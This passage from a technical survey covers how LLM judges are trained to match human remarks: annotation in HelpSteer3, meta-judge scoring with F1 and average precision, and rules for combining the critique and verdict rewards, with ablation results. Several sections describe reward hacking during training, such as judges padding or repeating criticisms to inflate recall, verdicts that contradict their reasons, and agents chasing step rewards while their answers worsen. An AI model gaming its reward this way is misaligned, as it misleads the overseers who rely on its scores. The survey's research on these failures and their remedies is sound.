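For HelpSteer3, a dataset built by Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions compared pairs of answers instead of rating single translations. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for programming questions. They could use a search engine but not a language model.

The annotators first rated each answer on its own and explained its helpfulness in 50 to 250 words, without mentioning the other answer. Then they chose the better one and justified the choice in 10 to 50 words. The guidelines banned vague statements, lists and phrases like "I think that", and told annotators to weigh faults by their effect rather than count them, unlike the MQM formula. For example, if a user asks who won the 2024 European football championship, an answer that names Spain but gets the date and city wrong is better than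 one that names England and gets both right.

To keep the format uniform, annotators had to begin each justification by stating which response was better and by how much, so each remark contains the preference label. If a program compares the whole remark with a judge's critique, the critique may score well just for favoring the same answer. Deleting the first sentence would often remove the annotator's main reason too.

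As in HelpSteer2-Preference, the researchers also dropped outlying annotations. For each sample, they kept the three annotations that agreed most about the strength of the preference. This may discard the remarks of an annotator who alone notices a serious fault and so gives a very different verdict from the others.

The length limit also affected the content. Justifications averaged 215 characters in HelpSteer3, which limited them to one or two sentences, and 483 in the earlier HelpSteer2-Preference, which did not. Wang and colleagues counted how many justifications contained words associated with each of five qualities, such as correctness or length. Their percentages add up to an average of about 2.4 qualities per justification in the older dataset and about 1.6 in the newer one. The shorter justifications therefore covered more qualities per word but fewer overall. This comparison is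 rough, because keyword counts miss a good deal and the two datasets used different questions.

Annotators also wrote about what the guidelines drew their attention to. For programming answers, the guidelines included a question about whether the code had enough comments, and 38.0% of the justifications for these answers mentioned length or detail, compared with 31.3% for general questions.

### Splitting remarks into separate points

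A justification can point out two specific faults, but also include a compliment and restate the verdict. The faults have to be extracted before a program can compare them with a critique point by point. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 to extract them. Each point had to describe one specific problem and rest on evidence in the annotators' evaluations. GPT-5 could fill in details from the longer evaluations but not add its own opinions. It merged duplicates and discarded statements that were neutral, vague or contradicted by another annotator. The researchers checked 93 samples by hand and judged the points faithful to the originals.

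They then kept only comparisons with three to seven points, because they had seen that very short or very long lists often meant poor feedback. The rule is reasonable for building a test, but it also removes answers with one decisive flaw. It would exclude the Malayalam train sentence, although two of its three remarks are very precise.

Splitting can lose useful remarks, as one of their examples shows. A user insists that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotized by Margaret Thatcher. The first answer suggests that the user means Geoffrey Howe, who may have called himself "mesmerized". GPT-5 reduced three annotators' comments to three faults in this answer: it had no source for the quotation, it did not clearly deny the claim, and it digressed about metaphors. As intended, GPT-5 discarded an annotator's comment that the second answer was "less subjective". But it also discarded an annotator's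 observation that Hurd's first name was Douglas, because this was not a criticism of either answer. Douglas Hurd was one of Thatcher's ministers, so the annotator had worked out whom the user probably meant. When GPT-5 later judged the same pair of answers, it criticized the first for overlooking Douglas Hurd, which matched nothing on the list of faults.

Annotators can also write separate points from the start. For a second test set, on creative writing, Wang and colleagues asked annotators for an overall rationale and at least two strengths and two weaknesses for each of the two texts, with evidence. They write that this adds no burden beyond organizing one's reasons, but they report no annotation times, and writing eight points with evidence is clearly more work than writing a sentence or two. Requiring two weaknesses also pushes annotators to invent faults in good texts. Even with these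 instructions, the researchers needed another model to merge repetitions and remove vague comments, and they lost 143 of the 350 samples because annotators disagreed.

### Inconsistent marking and reasons after the fact

Some disagreements between annotators come from gaps in the instructions. Thellmann and colleagues describe an English science question that says "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets", a mistake that the German translation repeats. Annotators could reasonably disagree about whether this is a translation error. About 8% of the errors that their human annotators marked overlapped with places where the English was odd. A sentence in the guidelines could settle how to mark such cases. Kayano and Sugawara (2025), in *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment*, cite research in which clear criteria and more context raised agreement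 between annotators. They recommend telling annotators what a translation is for and who will read it.

It is harder to know whether a remark gives the annotator's real reason. HelpSteer3 collected the justification after the choice, so an annotator who preferred an answer for its tidy layout could then look for a more respectable reason. He and colleagues also collected reasons afterwards, but deliberately, because explaining a judgment while making it can change the judgment. In ESA, annotators mark the faults first and then rate with the marks in view, which Kocmi and colleagues expect to make the rating more accurate. The ESA order is the closer model for a judge that will write its critique before its verdict, since the annotator has at least found the fault before deciding how much it matters.

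## Scoring the judge's critique against a human remark

An annotator and a judge rarely describe the same fault in the same words. Reinforcement learning needs a number for every critique, so researchers usually have another language model, called a meta-judge, compare the two texts point by point and measure how far they agree.

### From two texts to a number

The procedure has four steps:

1. List the separate points in the remark and in the critique.
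2. Drop the trivial ones.
3. Pair up the points that mean the same thing.
4. Compute a score from the number of human points, judge's points and pairs.

In the advertising example, the annotators made four points: A doesn't name the product, uses hashtags and is too long, and B omits the idea of playing in advance. Suppose a judge prefers B and gives three reasons: A is too long, B labels its options clearly, and A never names the product. The first and third reasons match the annotators' points, but the second doesn't match any of them.

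RM-NLHF, the training method in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, puts all four steps into one request. The judge writes a short summary of its reasons, and the meta-judge looks in that summary and the human remark for key arguments, meaning reasons strong enough to settle the choice alone. If the remark names a fatal error, such as a serious factual mistake or a harmful statement, the meta-judge ignores the rest of the remark. Two points match only if they have the same meaning and favor the same response, so praising A for its detail does not match praising B for its detail.

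The critique in the French Revolution example has the right verdict but scores 0, because its praise is for A's structure and the human remark is a complaint about B's accuracy.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the human remarks are already split into separate points and the judge lists its reasons with the most important first, so the meta-judge only has to match them. For each human point, it finds the closest reason and grades the match from 0 to 1. A reason that barely touches on the point gets 0.25, and one that calls an answer better without saying why gets 0.

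One comparison involves a story about characters from the manga series *Naruto*. Annotators made three points, including the complaint that answer A gave a dragon the same name as an established character, Hinata. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote only that A "has a Hinata dragon". It scored 0.25 on that point and 0 on the other two, an average of 8.3%. DeepSeek-R1 explained the duplicate name, covered the other two points, and scored 100%.

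### Precision, recall, F1 and average precision

Precision is the share of the judge's points that match, and recall is the share of the human points that the judge found. F1 combines the two:

precision = matches / judge's points

recall = matches / human points

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The last formula simplifies to 2 × matches / (judge's points + human points). In the advertising example, precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4 and F1 is 4/7, or 0.571. F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. If a critique has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, their ordinary average is 0.55, but F1 is only 0.18.

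Unlike F1, average precision depends on the order of the judge's points. It is calculated by taking the precision of the judge's list up to and including each match, adding these values, and dividing by the number of human points. If there are four human points and the judge's matches are in places 1 and 3, the precision is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is (1 + 0.667) / 4 = 0.417. If the judge moves its second match up to place 2, the average precision rises to (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5.

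| Places of the two matches | Precision | Recall | F1 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.571 | 0.500 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.571 | 0.417 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.571 | 0.292 |

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* uses average precision in training to encourage judges to begin with the reasons that people share. But the formula gives all human points equal weight, so a judge that opens with the hashtags gets as much credit as one that opens with the missing product name, which is surely the worse fault in an advertisement.

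The score also depends on which points the meta-judge classifies as trivial. The same critique's F1 rises from 0.571 to 0.667 if the meta-judge drops the judge's comment about clear labels, and to 0.8 if it also drops the annotators' point about hashtags.

### The test on 49 critiques

RM-NLHF used its 49 hand-labeled critiques to test which score best identifies a sound critique. Three models predicted the labels, either by grading each critique directly or by comparing it with the human remark on all points or only the core ones.

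| Meta-judge | Price per million tokens | Right without the remark | Right with F1 on all points | Right with F1 on core points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $15.00 | 73% (36 of 49) | 86% (42) | 92% (45) |
| GPT-5 mini | $2.00 | 49% (24) | 78% (38) | 86% (42) |
| GPT-4o mini | $0.60 | 27% (13) | 76% (37) | 73% (36) |

All three models did better with the remark, and a cheap model with the remark beat an expensive one without it. The researchers chose GPT-5 mini with F1 on core points for training, which means accepting a wrong grade on about one critique in seven. (It was also slow. For a judge with 7 billion parameters, scoring took 113 seconds of each training step, longer than the 95 seconds the judge needed to write its output, though the two can overlap.)

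Forty-nine cases are too few to establish much more than that, since each critique is worth two percentage points. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 84% without the remark and from about 81% to 97% with it. The test also can't show that core points work better than all points. Core points were ahead by three critiques with Gemini and by four with GPT-5 mini, but behind by one with GPT-4o mini. The highest score, 46 out of 49, came from Gemini using recall on all points. The researchers also picked their method after seeing how it did on these same critiques, which tends to make the chosen method look better than it is.

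Without the remark, GPT-4o mini labeled only 13 of the 49 critiques correctly, while random guessing would get about half right. With F1 on core points, it got 36 right. If 13 of the critiques were sound, a model would get 13 right by approving all of them and 36 by rejecting all of them. The paper doesn't give the number of sound critiques, so GPT-4o mini may not have distinguished sound critiques from unsound ones in either case. If 13 were sound, rejecting every critique would also have matched Gemini's direct grading.

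The two methods also measured somewhat different things. Under the instructions for direct grading, a critique had to be accurate but did not have to identify the faults that mattered, so a true but petty critique could pass. The instructions for the other method called for decisive arguments. Some of the gap may therefore come from the wording, and a better prompt might narrow it.

An earlier and larger experiment points the same way, though it also has a flaw. In *The Critique of Critique*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 grade 300 critiques, once with a single mark from 1 to 7 and once by splitting them into points and computing an F1. The F1 was much closer to the human scores, but those scores came from the same formula, except that students decided which points were right. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 can carry out the procedure about as well as a student, but it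 is weaker evidence that the procedure measures what makes a critique good.

### One reason for each point

A judge could cover several human points with one broad statement. "Answer A ignores the instructions" arguably covers the missing name, the hashtags and the excess length. If all three matches counted, the judge would reach a recall of 0.75 with this one sentence, without showing that it had checked anything.

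*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* prevents this with one-to-one matching. Each of the judge's reasons can match at most one human point, and each human point at most one reason, so the broad statement could earn at most a quarter of the credit. (It would probably earn less, since the meta-judge is also told to give nothing for vague criticism.)

When the judge's reasons can be paired with the human points in more than one way, the judge gets the highest total that any pairing gives. Suppose its first reason fits human point 1 perfectly, which scores 1, and point 2 fairly well, which scores 0.75. Its second reason scores 0.75 on point 1 and 0 on point 2. Pairing the first reason with point 1 gives a total of 1, because the second reason is left with point 2 and adds nothing. Pairing the first reason with point 2 and the second with point 1 gives 1.5, so the judge gets 1.5. The judge's recall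 for that comparison is its total divided by the number of human points, and rationale consistency is the average of these recalls.

One-to-one matching also penalizes a judge for combining points. "Answer A leaves out the product's name and is too long" contains two specific, correct observations but counts as one reason. A judge trained this way must learn to put each fault on its own line. That is harmless if the list is only for training, but the penalty makes it unfair to compare judges that write lists with judges that write paragraphs.

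### Two evaluators in close agreement

A language model does the matching, so the scores might depend on which model is used. To check, the same researchers scored a set of judges twice, once with Qwen-Plus, a model without extended reasoning, and once with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. The two sets of scores agreed almost perfectly, with a typical difference of 0.006 and an R² of 0.983, where 1 would mean that one set predicts the other exactly.

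The agreement between the two evaluators makes it unlikely that a judge's rank depends on which one was used, but it does not show that the matches are correct. Both evaluators are language models given the same instructions, so they may make the same mistakes, such as counting a reason as a match when it uses the right vocabulary but gets the fault wrong. The researchers checked by hand that GPT-5 had split the remarks faithfully, but they report no such check of the matching.

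The figure also doesn't show that the evaluators agree about individual critiques. Each score is an average over 1,000 comparisons with about 4,370 human points. If the two evaluators disagreed about one point in ten, with neither more generous than the other, their disagreements would mostly cancel out. Their averages would typically differ by only about 0.005, which is as close as the real averages are.

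Totals can hide mistakes even within a single comparison. In the example about Margaret Thatcher, GPT-5 gave one reason about the first answer's digression on metaphors and another about the second answer's plain denial of the claim. The published record pairs each reason with the wrong human point and gives both full marks. This may be a misprint, but the total would be the same either way.

Training depends on these individual scores. In the advertising example, missing one of the two matches would cut the F1 from 0.571 to 0.286, and GRPO would then push the judge away from a good critique. *The Critique of Critique* gives a rough idea of how often this might happen. When GPT-4 judged whether a critique covered a given point, it agreed with the human labels 85% to 87% of the time. A student who had not helped with the labeling agreed with the labels on 85% to 86% of a sample, so some of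 GPT-4's errors are probably cases on which people also disagree.

The check also differed from how the meta-judge was used. To save time in training, the researchers did the matching with Qwen3-Turbo, a smaller model than either of the two they had compared. A judge in training adapts to its meta-judge, so if the meta-judge scores a certain kind of reason too highly, the judge will learn to write more reasons of that kind. Testing the meta-judge on judges that never trained against it can't reveal this.

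### Long lists and repeated points

Adding another point to a critique never lowers its recall. RM-NLHF first used recall as the reward, and its judge learned to write too many criticisms. The training reward rose while benchmark performance fell. Recall had done well in the test on 49 critiques, but the judge that wrote them had no incentive to pad them.

Switching to F1 penalizes padding, because every unmatched point lowers precision. Average precision protects less against padding because only matches add to it. Extra reasons at the end of a list can't lower the score, and one that happens to match raises it.

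| Judge's list, with four human points | Recall | F1 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 reasons, matches in places 1 and 3 | 0.50 | 0.571 | 0.417 |
| 20 reasons, matches in places 1, 3, 12 and 20 | 1.00 | 0.333 | 0.529 |

The test in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* fixes the number of reasons, so a judge can't pad its list. That limit doesn't apply in training, so a judge could in theory gain by adding guesses to the end of its critique.

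Even with F1, RM-NLHF still had trouble late in long training runs, when the judge began to repeat the same criticism. Its output grew very long and its critique reward rose, while its verdicts got worse. Repetition shouldn't raise the reward, because a repeated criticism adds no new point. The meta-judge probably miscounted, since a language model that has to extract, match and count in a single pass can easily credit the same match twice.

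The remedy was an extra instruction telling the meta-judge to check for repetition first and, if the critique makes the same point several times, to give it 0 and stop. This rule is blunt, because many careful writers state their main reason at the beginning and return to it in the conclusion, and a strict meta-judge could give their critiques 0.

### Shared words and shared meaning

Embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or sentences, can measure the overall similarity of two texts with less computation than comparing them point by point. BERTScore, a well-known measure of this type, computes an embedding for each word in its context, finds the most similar word in the other text, and averages the similarities. It needs only a small model and gives the same result every time, which makes it tempting for grading translations, where remarks are short and plentiful.

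Similar wording is a poor guide to whether two people found the same fault. "Answer A is accurate, but answer B gets the date wrong" is nearly identical to "Answer B is accurate, but answer A gets the date wrong", though they make opposite claims. "Too long" and "runs to 130 characters" share no words but may describe the same fault. A judge rewarded for similar wording can learn the annotators' favorite phrases without learning to find the same faults.

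RM-NLHF requires a match to concern the same answer and take the same side, which deals with the first problem. A language model that can interpret a character limit can deal with the second. The researchers call their measure "similarity", but it counts matched points and doesn't use embeddings. RM-NLHF's rule can also be too strict. If the annotator criticizes A for leaving out the product's name and the judge praises B for including it, the rule doesn't match the two remarks, even though they point to the same difference. In the Thatcher example, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* gave full credit for such a pair.

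### Good points the annotator left out

F1 penalizes the judge for making good points that the annotator never mentioned. Suppose the remark names two faults, and the judge finds both of them and two more that are just as real. The judge's F1 is 0.667, and it could raise this to 1 by leaving out the two extra faults.

This could happen often, because people write less than models do. In *The Critique of Critique*, human critiques made an average of 3.31 points and model-written ones 8.10. If a model-written critique of average length covered everything in an average human one, its F1 would be 0.58.

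Counting only core points helps a little, because the meta-judge then no longer lowers the judge's score for minor observations. But the rule about fatal errors can make the scoring worse. RM-NLHF gives the critique reward only when F1 is above 0.5. If the remark names a fatal error, there is just one human point. A judge that names only this error gets an F1 of 1, and a judge that adds another key argument gets 0.667. With two additional arguments, it gets exactly 0.5 and therefore no reward, even though it found the fatal error.

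*The Critique of Critique* defines precision differently to solve this problem. GPT-4 checks whether each of the judge's points is factually correct, and a correct point counts even if it isn't in the reference critique. Recall still measures how much of the reference the judge covered. The check works best when GPT-4 has a model answer to compare with, and a poem has none. Without a model answer, GPT-4's agreement with the human labels fell from 88% to 81% on model-written critiques and from 89% to 86% on human ones. The check also accepts any true statement, however petty, so a judge could keep its precision high by filling its critique with safe remarks about formatting.

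Lai and colleagues use a meta-judge that gives a yes-or-no answer instead of a count. It picks out the key reasons in a reference critique and checks whether the judge's critique covers them. It doesn't penalize additional points. Their HelpSteer3 references, which draw on several annotators, are also less likely to lack a good point. But a judge that finds three of four key reasons gets the same grade as one that finds none.

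If a judge isn't penalized for raising extra points, it again has an incentive to list every fault it can. In *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the judge loses credit for missing or misstating a key point but not for raising others. Its critiques were about as long as those of judges trained with other rewards, so it does not seem to have padded them with extra faults.

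## Combining the critique score with the verdict

Reinforcement learning needs a single reward for each rollout, but a judge's output gets two grades, one for whether the verdict matches the human label and one for how well the critique matches the human remark. The developer has to choose a rule for combining them.

Rewarding the critique score alone doesn't work. When Wang and colleagues tried it in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons, because its reward didn't depend on the verdict.

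### The four rules

The usual rule ignores the critique:

outcome only: reward = 1 if the verdict is right, and 0 if it is wrong.

RM-NLHF keeps this reward and adds a bonus when the critique matches the remark:

gated bonus: reward = 1 + λ if the verdict is right and F1 is above 0.5, 1 if the verdict is right and F1 is 0.5 or lower, and 0 if the verdict is wrong.

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. Paying a bonus only when the verdict is right is called gating. Li and colleagues use the same gate without the threshold, so a right verdict earns 1 plus λ times the critique score, and every improvement in the critique counts. (Both methods also give −1 to a rollout in the wrong format.)

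*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* multiplies the two grades, with average precision as the critique score:

product: reward = critique score if the verdict is right, and 0 if it is wrong.

R-Align, the method by Lai and colleagues, has a meta-judge that either accepts or rejects the critique:

all or nothing: reward = 1 if the verdict is right and the meta-judge accepts the critique, and 0 otherwise.

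### One group of rollouts under each rule

Suppose a judge produces four rollouts for one pair of answers. Three have the right verdict, with critique scores of 0.8, 0.3 and 0. The fourth has the wrong verdict but a critique score of 0.6. The table shows each reward, with its advantage in brackets. It assumes that λ is 0.5 and that R-Align's meta-judge accepts critiques that score above 0.5.

| Rollout | Outcome only | Gated bonus | Product | All or nothing |
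|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 0.8 | 1 (+0.25) | 1.5 (+0.625) | 0.8 (+0.525) | 1 (+0.75) |
| Right, 0.3 | 1 (+0.25) | 1 (+0.125) | 0.3 (+0.025) | 0 (−0.25) |
| Right, 0 | 1 (+0.25) | 1 (+0.125) | 0 (−0.275) | 0 (−0.25) |
| Wrong, 0.6 | 0 (−0.75) | 0 (−0.875) | 0 (−0.275) | 0 (−0.25) |
| Mean reward | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.275 | 0.25 |

The advantages here are simply the reward minus the group mean. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives the formulas for this version, known as Dr. GRPO, and for standard GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation. Dividing changes the size of the advantages in a group but not their order or sign. (Lai and colleagues trained with PPO, an older method that doesn't compare rollouts within a group, so the last column only illustrates their rule.)

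The gated bonus reinforces all three correct verdicts, most strongly the one with the best critique. The product rule barely reinforces the critique that scored 0.3, and the all-or-nothing rule discourages it.

Under the gated bonus, a right verdict without a bonus can also have a negative advantage if λ times the share of rollouts that earn the bonus is larger than the share with wrong verdicts. In the example, 0.5 × 25% is less than 25%, so the advantage is positive. With λ at 1, the two would be equal and the advantage would be 0. As a judge becomes more accurate, its wrong verdicts become rarer, so training gradually gives more weight to the critiques even if λ stays the same.

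A critique reward also provides a training signal in groups where every verdict is right, which the outcome reward can't do. Li and colleagues show that under their rule, the advantage in such a group is λ times the difference between a critique's score and the group's average.

Standard GRPO can give small differences in critique scores too much weight. Suppose all four verdicts are right and the critiques score 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. With λ at 0.5, Li's rule gives rewards of 1.4, 1.35, 1.35 and 1.3, and advantages of +0.05, 0, 0 and −0.05. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.035, gives +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, which is about as large as the advantages for a right and a wrong verdict in a mixed group. The division also cancels λ, so lowering it would have no effect on this group. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by not dividing by the standard deviation. A threshold avoids it in this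 case because all four critiques score above 0.5 and earn the same bonus, but it hides real differences between them.

### Right verdicts that earn nothing

Under the product rule, a right verdict with no matched reason gets the same reward as a wrong verdict. This makes sense if the judge was guessing. When critiques miss the point the human made, their verdicts are right only about half the time, so the two rollouts at the bottom of the worked example may differ only in luck. Giving them the same reward keeps training from rewarding that luck.

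The product rule does harm when a sound critique is wrongly scored 0. In the French Revolution example, suppose the judge prefers answer A because B omits the economic crisis. That is a good reason, but the human remark is about B's historical inaccuracies, so the judge's critique may well score 0. The product rule would then treat the judge as if it had chosen B, while the gated bonus would still give 1 for the right verdict.

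Vague remarks are a bigger problem for the product rule. If the annotator wrote only "Missed some parts", the meta-judge may find nothing specific to match and give every critique in the group a score of 0. Every reward is then 0 whether or not the verdict is correct, so the judge can't learn even from the pair's preference label. With the gated bonus, the judge would still get the ordinary outcome reward for that pair. The product rule therefore depends more on specific remarks, and *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* used it only after converting the HelpSteer3 remarks into lists of specific points.

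The all-or-nothing rule is even stricter, because a partly matching critique also earns nothing. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that strict matching could penalize valid alternative reasons, but they doubt this matters much in practice, because strong models rarely fail the test. On HelpSteer3, their meta-judge rejected the critiques behind only 11.7% of GPT-5's correct verdicts and 12.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's, both with extended reasoning. They take this agreement to mean that the reasons for a preference are fairly objective.

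But Gemini 3 Pro both compiled the reference critiques from the annotators' comments and did the grading. The low rates may partly show that strong language models express similar reasons in similar ways. They are also weak evidence about smaller judges in training. Before training, the meta-judge rejected the critiques behind 40.0% of the right verdicts from Qwen3-14B, one of the models Lai and colleagues trained. Some of these verdicts were probably lucky guesses and others probably rested on valid reasons that the reference lacked, but the rule treats both the same way.

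### Why a wrong verdict earns no bonus

In the worked example, the rollout with the wrong verdict had a critique score of 0.6, but none of the four rules rewarded that score. GRPO therefore discourages any correct observations in such a rollout along with the mistaken verdict. For example, a judge might correctly notice that an advertisement leaves out the product's name, but then give too much weight to its style and choose it anyway.

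Wang and colleagues justify the gate in RM-NLHF by their finding that wrong verdicts almost always come with bad critiques. A high critique score for a wrong verdict is therefore likely to be the meta-judge's mistake. Suppose 5% of critiques with wrong verdicts are sound, compared with 70% of those with right verdicts, and the meta-judge correctly grades 86% of sound critiques and 86% of bad ones. Without a gate, about three quarters of the bonuses for wrong verdicts would go to bad critiques, compared with about 7% of the bonuses for right verdicts.

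A gate also reduces the reward a judge can gain by improving its critiques while making its verdicts less accurate. The table compares the average rewards of two imaginary judges, assuming that each judge's critiques match the remark equally often whether its verdict is right or wrong.

| Rule | 80% of verdicts right, 40% of critiques match | 70% of verdicts right, 70% of critiques match |
|---|---|---|
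| Outcome only | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Bonus without a gate, λ = 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Gated bonus, λ = 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.945 |
| Gated bonus, λ = 1 | 1.12 | 1.19 |
| All or nothing | 0.32 | 0.49 |

When λ is 0.5, the judge with less accurate verdicts gets a higher reward than the other judge if there is no gate, and a slightly lower one if there is. When λ is 1, it gets a higher reward even with the gate. The less accurate judge does best under the all-or-nothing rule, and the product rule would give the same figures if every critique scored either 0 or 1. Gating therefore reduces the incentive to give up accuracy but doesn't always remove it. Li and colleagues similarly note that their own rule never ranks a wrong verdict above a right one, but that the judge with the highest average reward isn't necessarily the most accurate.

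Sun and colleagues do without a gate. They score a judgment as

total = (correctness + λ × critique quality) / (1 + λ),

where correctness is 1 or 0 and λ is below 1. A wrong verdict keeps some credit for its reasons, but a right verdict always scores higher. They can do this safely because they use the total only to rank a fixed set of judgments and choose training pairs. No judge in training can raise its average by trading one grade for the other.

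### Evidence from other kinds of training

Researchers training models for other tasks have seen this trade. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) studies models that edit video with a series of tools. One model received a reward for its finished edits plus a fixed-weight reward for the quality of its steps. After 30 updates, the reward for steps was still rising while the reward for finished edits fell. In the end, 44.1% of its attempts ran out of room before it delivered anything, compared with 0.3% for a model trained on results alone.

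The researchers fixed this without a gate by reducing the step reward's weight to zero between updates 20 and 30. On three of the four task types, the model then did about as well as one trained only on results (0.568 and 0.559). On the fourth, it improved by 0.141 over the untrained model, compared with 0.050 for training on results alone. None of the four judge rules includes such a schedule, although it would limit the time a judge has to learn its meta-judge's weaknesses.

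*ReCode* (2025) uses a gate to train models that write programs. A second model grades the reasoning behind each program, and the grade counts only if the program passes its tests. According to the paper, adding the reasoning grade to the test reward instead lets a model raise its grade without writing better code.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes an agent that learned to earn rewards for good working habits while its answers got worse. This stopped once those rewards depended on the answer being correct. According to the same collection, this gating fails when the task is so hard that the model almost never succeeds, because the model then gets too few rewards to learn from.

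A judge that compares two answers rarely has this problem, because even random guessing gets the verdict right half the time. But on a hard pair where the judge has only a 20% chance of choosing the right answer, all four rollouts will be wrong in 41% of groups. With a gated reward, the judge will learn nothing from those groups, even if some of the critiques are good.

### Removing parts of RM-NLHF

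Wang and colleagues first tested the gated bonus on its own. They trained one model with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion for 150 steps on HelpSteer3, where every pair has human remarks. After about 70 steps, both models consistently outperformed their outcome-only versions.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on a much larger collection, about a fifth of which had human critiques. For the rest, a second model called MetaRM predicted the critique reward. To see what each part contributed, they repeated the training once without the gate and once without any critique reward. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on seven benchmarks.

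| Benchmark | Full method | Without the gate | Without critique reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 73.81 | 72.96 | 71.25 |
| RewardBench 2 | 57.57 | 55.29 | 54.40 |
| SCAN-HPD | 68.22 | 69.44 | 67.09 |
| HREF | 69.26 | 68.18 | 66.50 |
| LitBench | 65.83 | 65.12 | 65.40 |
| WQ-Arena | 54.16 | 53.37 | 53.14 |
| WPB | 55.21 | 55.39 | 53.25 |
| Mean | 63.44 | 62.82 | 61.58 |

The critique reward raised the mean score across seven benchmarks by 1.9 percentage points. The gain calculated from the paper's printed averages is 3.2 points, because the paper gives the full method's average as 64.81 when its seven scores average 63.44. The printed averages for the other two versions are correct. Scores rose on all seven benchmarks, from 0.4 points on LitBench, which covers creative writing, to 3.2 on RewardBench 2. This is encouraging because the human critiques all came from HelpSteer3.

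The gate made less difference. Removing it lowered the mean by 0.6 points (2.0 by the printed figures), though the version without it scored higher on SCAN-HPD and WPB. Even without a gate, the critique reward added 1.2 points. Each version has only one score per benchmark and no margin of error, so a 0.6-point difference could easily be due to chance.

The training curves are better evidence for the gate. The versions with and without it improved together at first, but later the one without it stopped improving or got worse. Wang and colleagues say the meta-judge's errors made training unstable and the gate fixed this. Their explanation also fits the video-editing results, where the problem took time to appear. The gate may therefore be more useful in long runs, like this one of 1,200 steps, than in short ones.

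### Results with the product rule

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* tested the product rule on two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The researchers trained each model twice on HelpSteer3, changing only the reward. They tested the resulting judges on RM-Bench, which contains subtle errors and misleading differences in style, and on JudgeBench, which contains difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

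| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Outcome only | 83.6% | 70.0% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | Product | 86.7% | 79.1% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Outcome only | 84.9% | 75.7% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Product | 87.1% | 82.0% | 84.6% |

These gains are larger than RM-NLHF's, but the models, data and benchmarks all differ, so the larger gains don't show that multiplying works better than adding a bonus. No judge in this comparison used a gated bonus. When Li and colleagues later reran both methods on smaller models, neither clearly beat the outcome reward.

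The larger model improved mainly on chat, knowledge and code. Its score rose from 68.7% to 74.9% on RM-Bench's chat questions and from 65.6% to 73.4% on JudgeBench's knowledge questions. Its mathematics score stayed at 82.1% on JudgeBench and fell from 95.9% to 95.5% on RM-Bench. The largest gain was on JudgeBench's code questions, from 76.2% to 95.2%, but there are only 42 of them, so the gain is eight questions.

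The product rule also improved the critiques. It raised rationale consistency, which outcome-only training had lowered, from 25% to 37%. Reasons that only praised one answer, which the outcome reward had made common, fell to 0.05%.

Some of the rise to 37% was predictable, because the test resembles the training reward and uses the same kind of data. The creative writing set is a harder test because it has different annotators. The product rule raised rationale consistency on that set only from 23.9% to 25.3%, whereas the outcome reward lowered it by seven points. So on unfamiliar material, the product rule mostly kept the critiques from getting worse.

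The two versions matched the human labels about equally often during training, but the one trained with the product rule did better on both benchmarks. The most likely explanation is that shortcuts worked well enough on HelpSteer3 but failed on questions designed to catch them, so the judge that learned to look for specific faults had an advantage.

R-Align's results also show a larger effect on critiques than on verdicts. On HelpSteer3, outcome-only training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-14B from 74.1% to 75.5%, and the all-or-nothing rule raised it to 76.3%. The share of correct verdicts whose critiques were rejected rose from 40.0% to 46.9% with outcome-only training and fell to 29.2% with the all-or-nothing rule. For the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy barely changed with either method, but the all-or-nothing rule cut the share of rejected critiques from 45.8% to 34.6%.

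### The added training time

RM-NLHF can save time by sending finished critiques to the meta-judge while the judge is still writing others. The table gives the time for one training step.

| Judge | Outcome only | RM-NLHF, one task after another | RM-NLHF, overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 156 seconds | 289 seconds (+85%) | 196 seconds (+26%) |
| 32 billion parameters | 655 seconds | 874 seconds (+33%) | 766 seconds (+17%) |

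The overlapping version adds about 13 hours to 1,200 training steps for the smaller judge and 37 hours for the larger one, on 32 graphics processors. Most of the extra time comes from MetaRM, which takes 41 seconds per step for the smaller judge and 197 for the larger. A developer with human remarks for every pair could leave out MetaRM, and the critique reward would then add almost nothing to the training time. The developer would still have to pay for the meta-judge, but a gate can reduce that cost because critiques with wrong verdicts get no reward and don't need a score.

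## Remarks compared with numerical ratings in translation grading

In RM-NLHF and similar methods, the judge learned from preference labels supplemented by remarks. Translation annotators usually give a rating from 0 to 100 instead of a preference label. A rating can carry several times as much information as a label, so remarks may add less to it. Sindhujan and colleagues collected both ratings and remarks for the same Malayalam translations and used them to train judges. Their method, ALOPE-RL, is the most direct test of using remarks alongside ratings.

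### The task and the models

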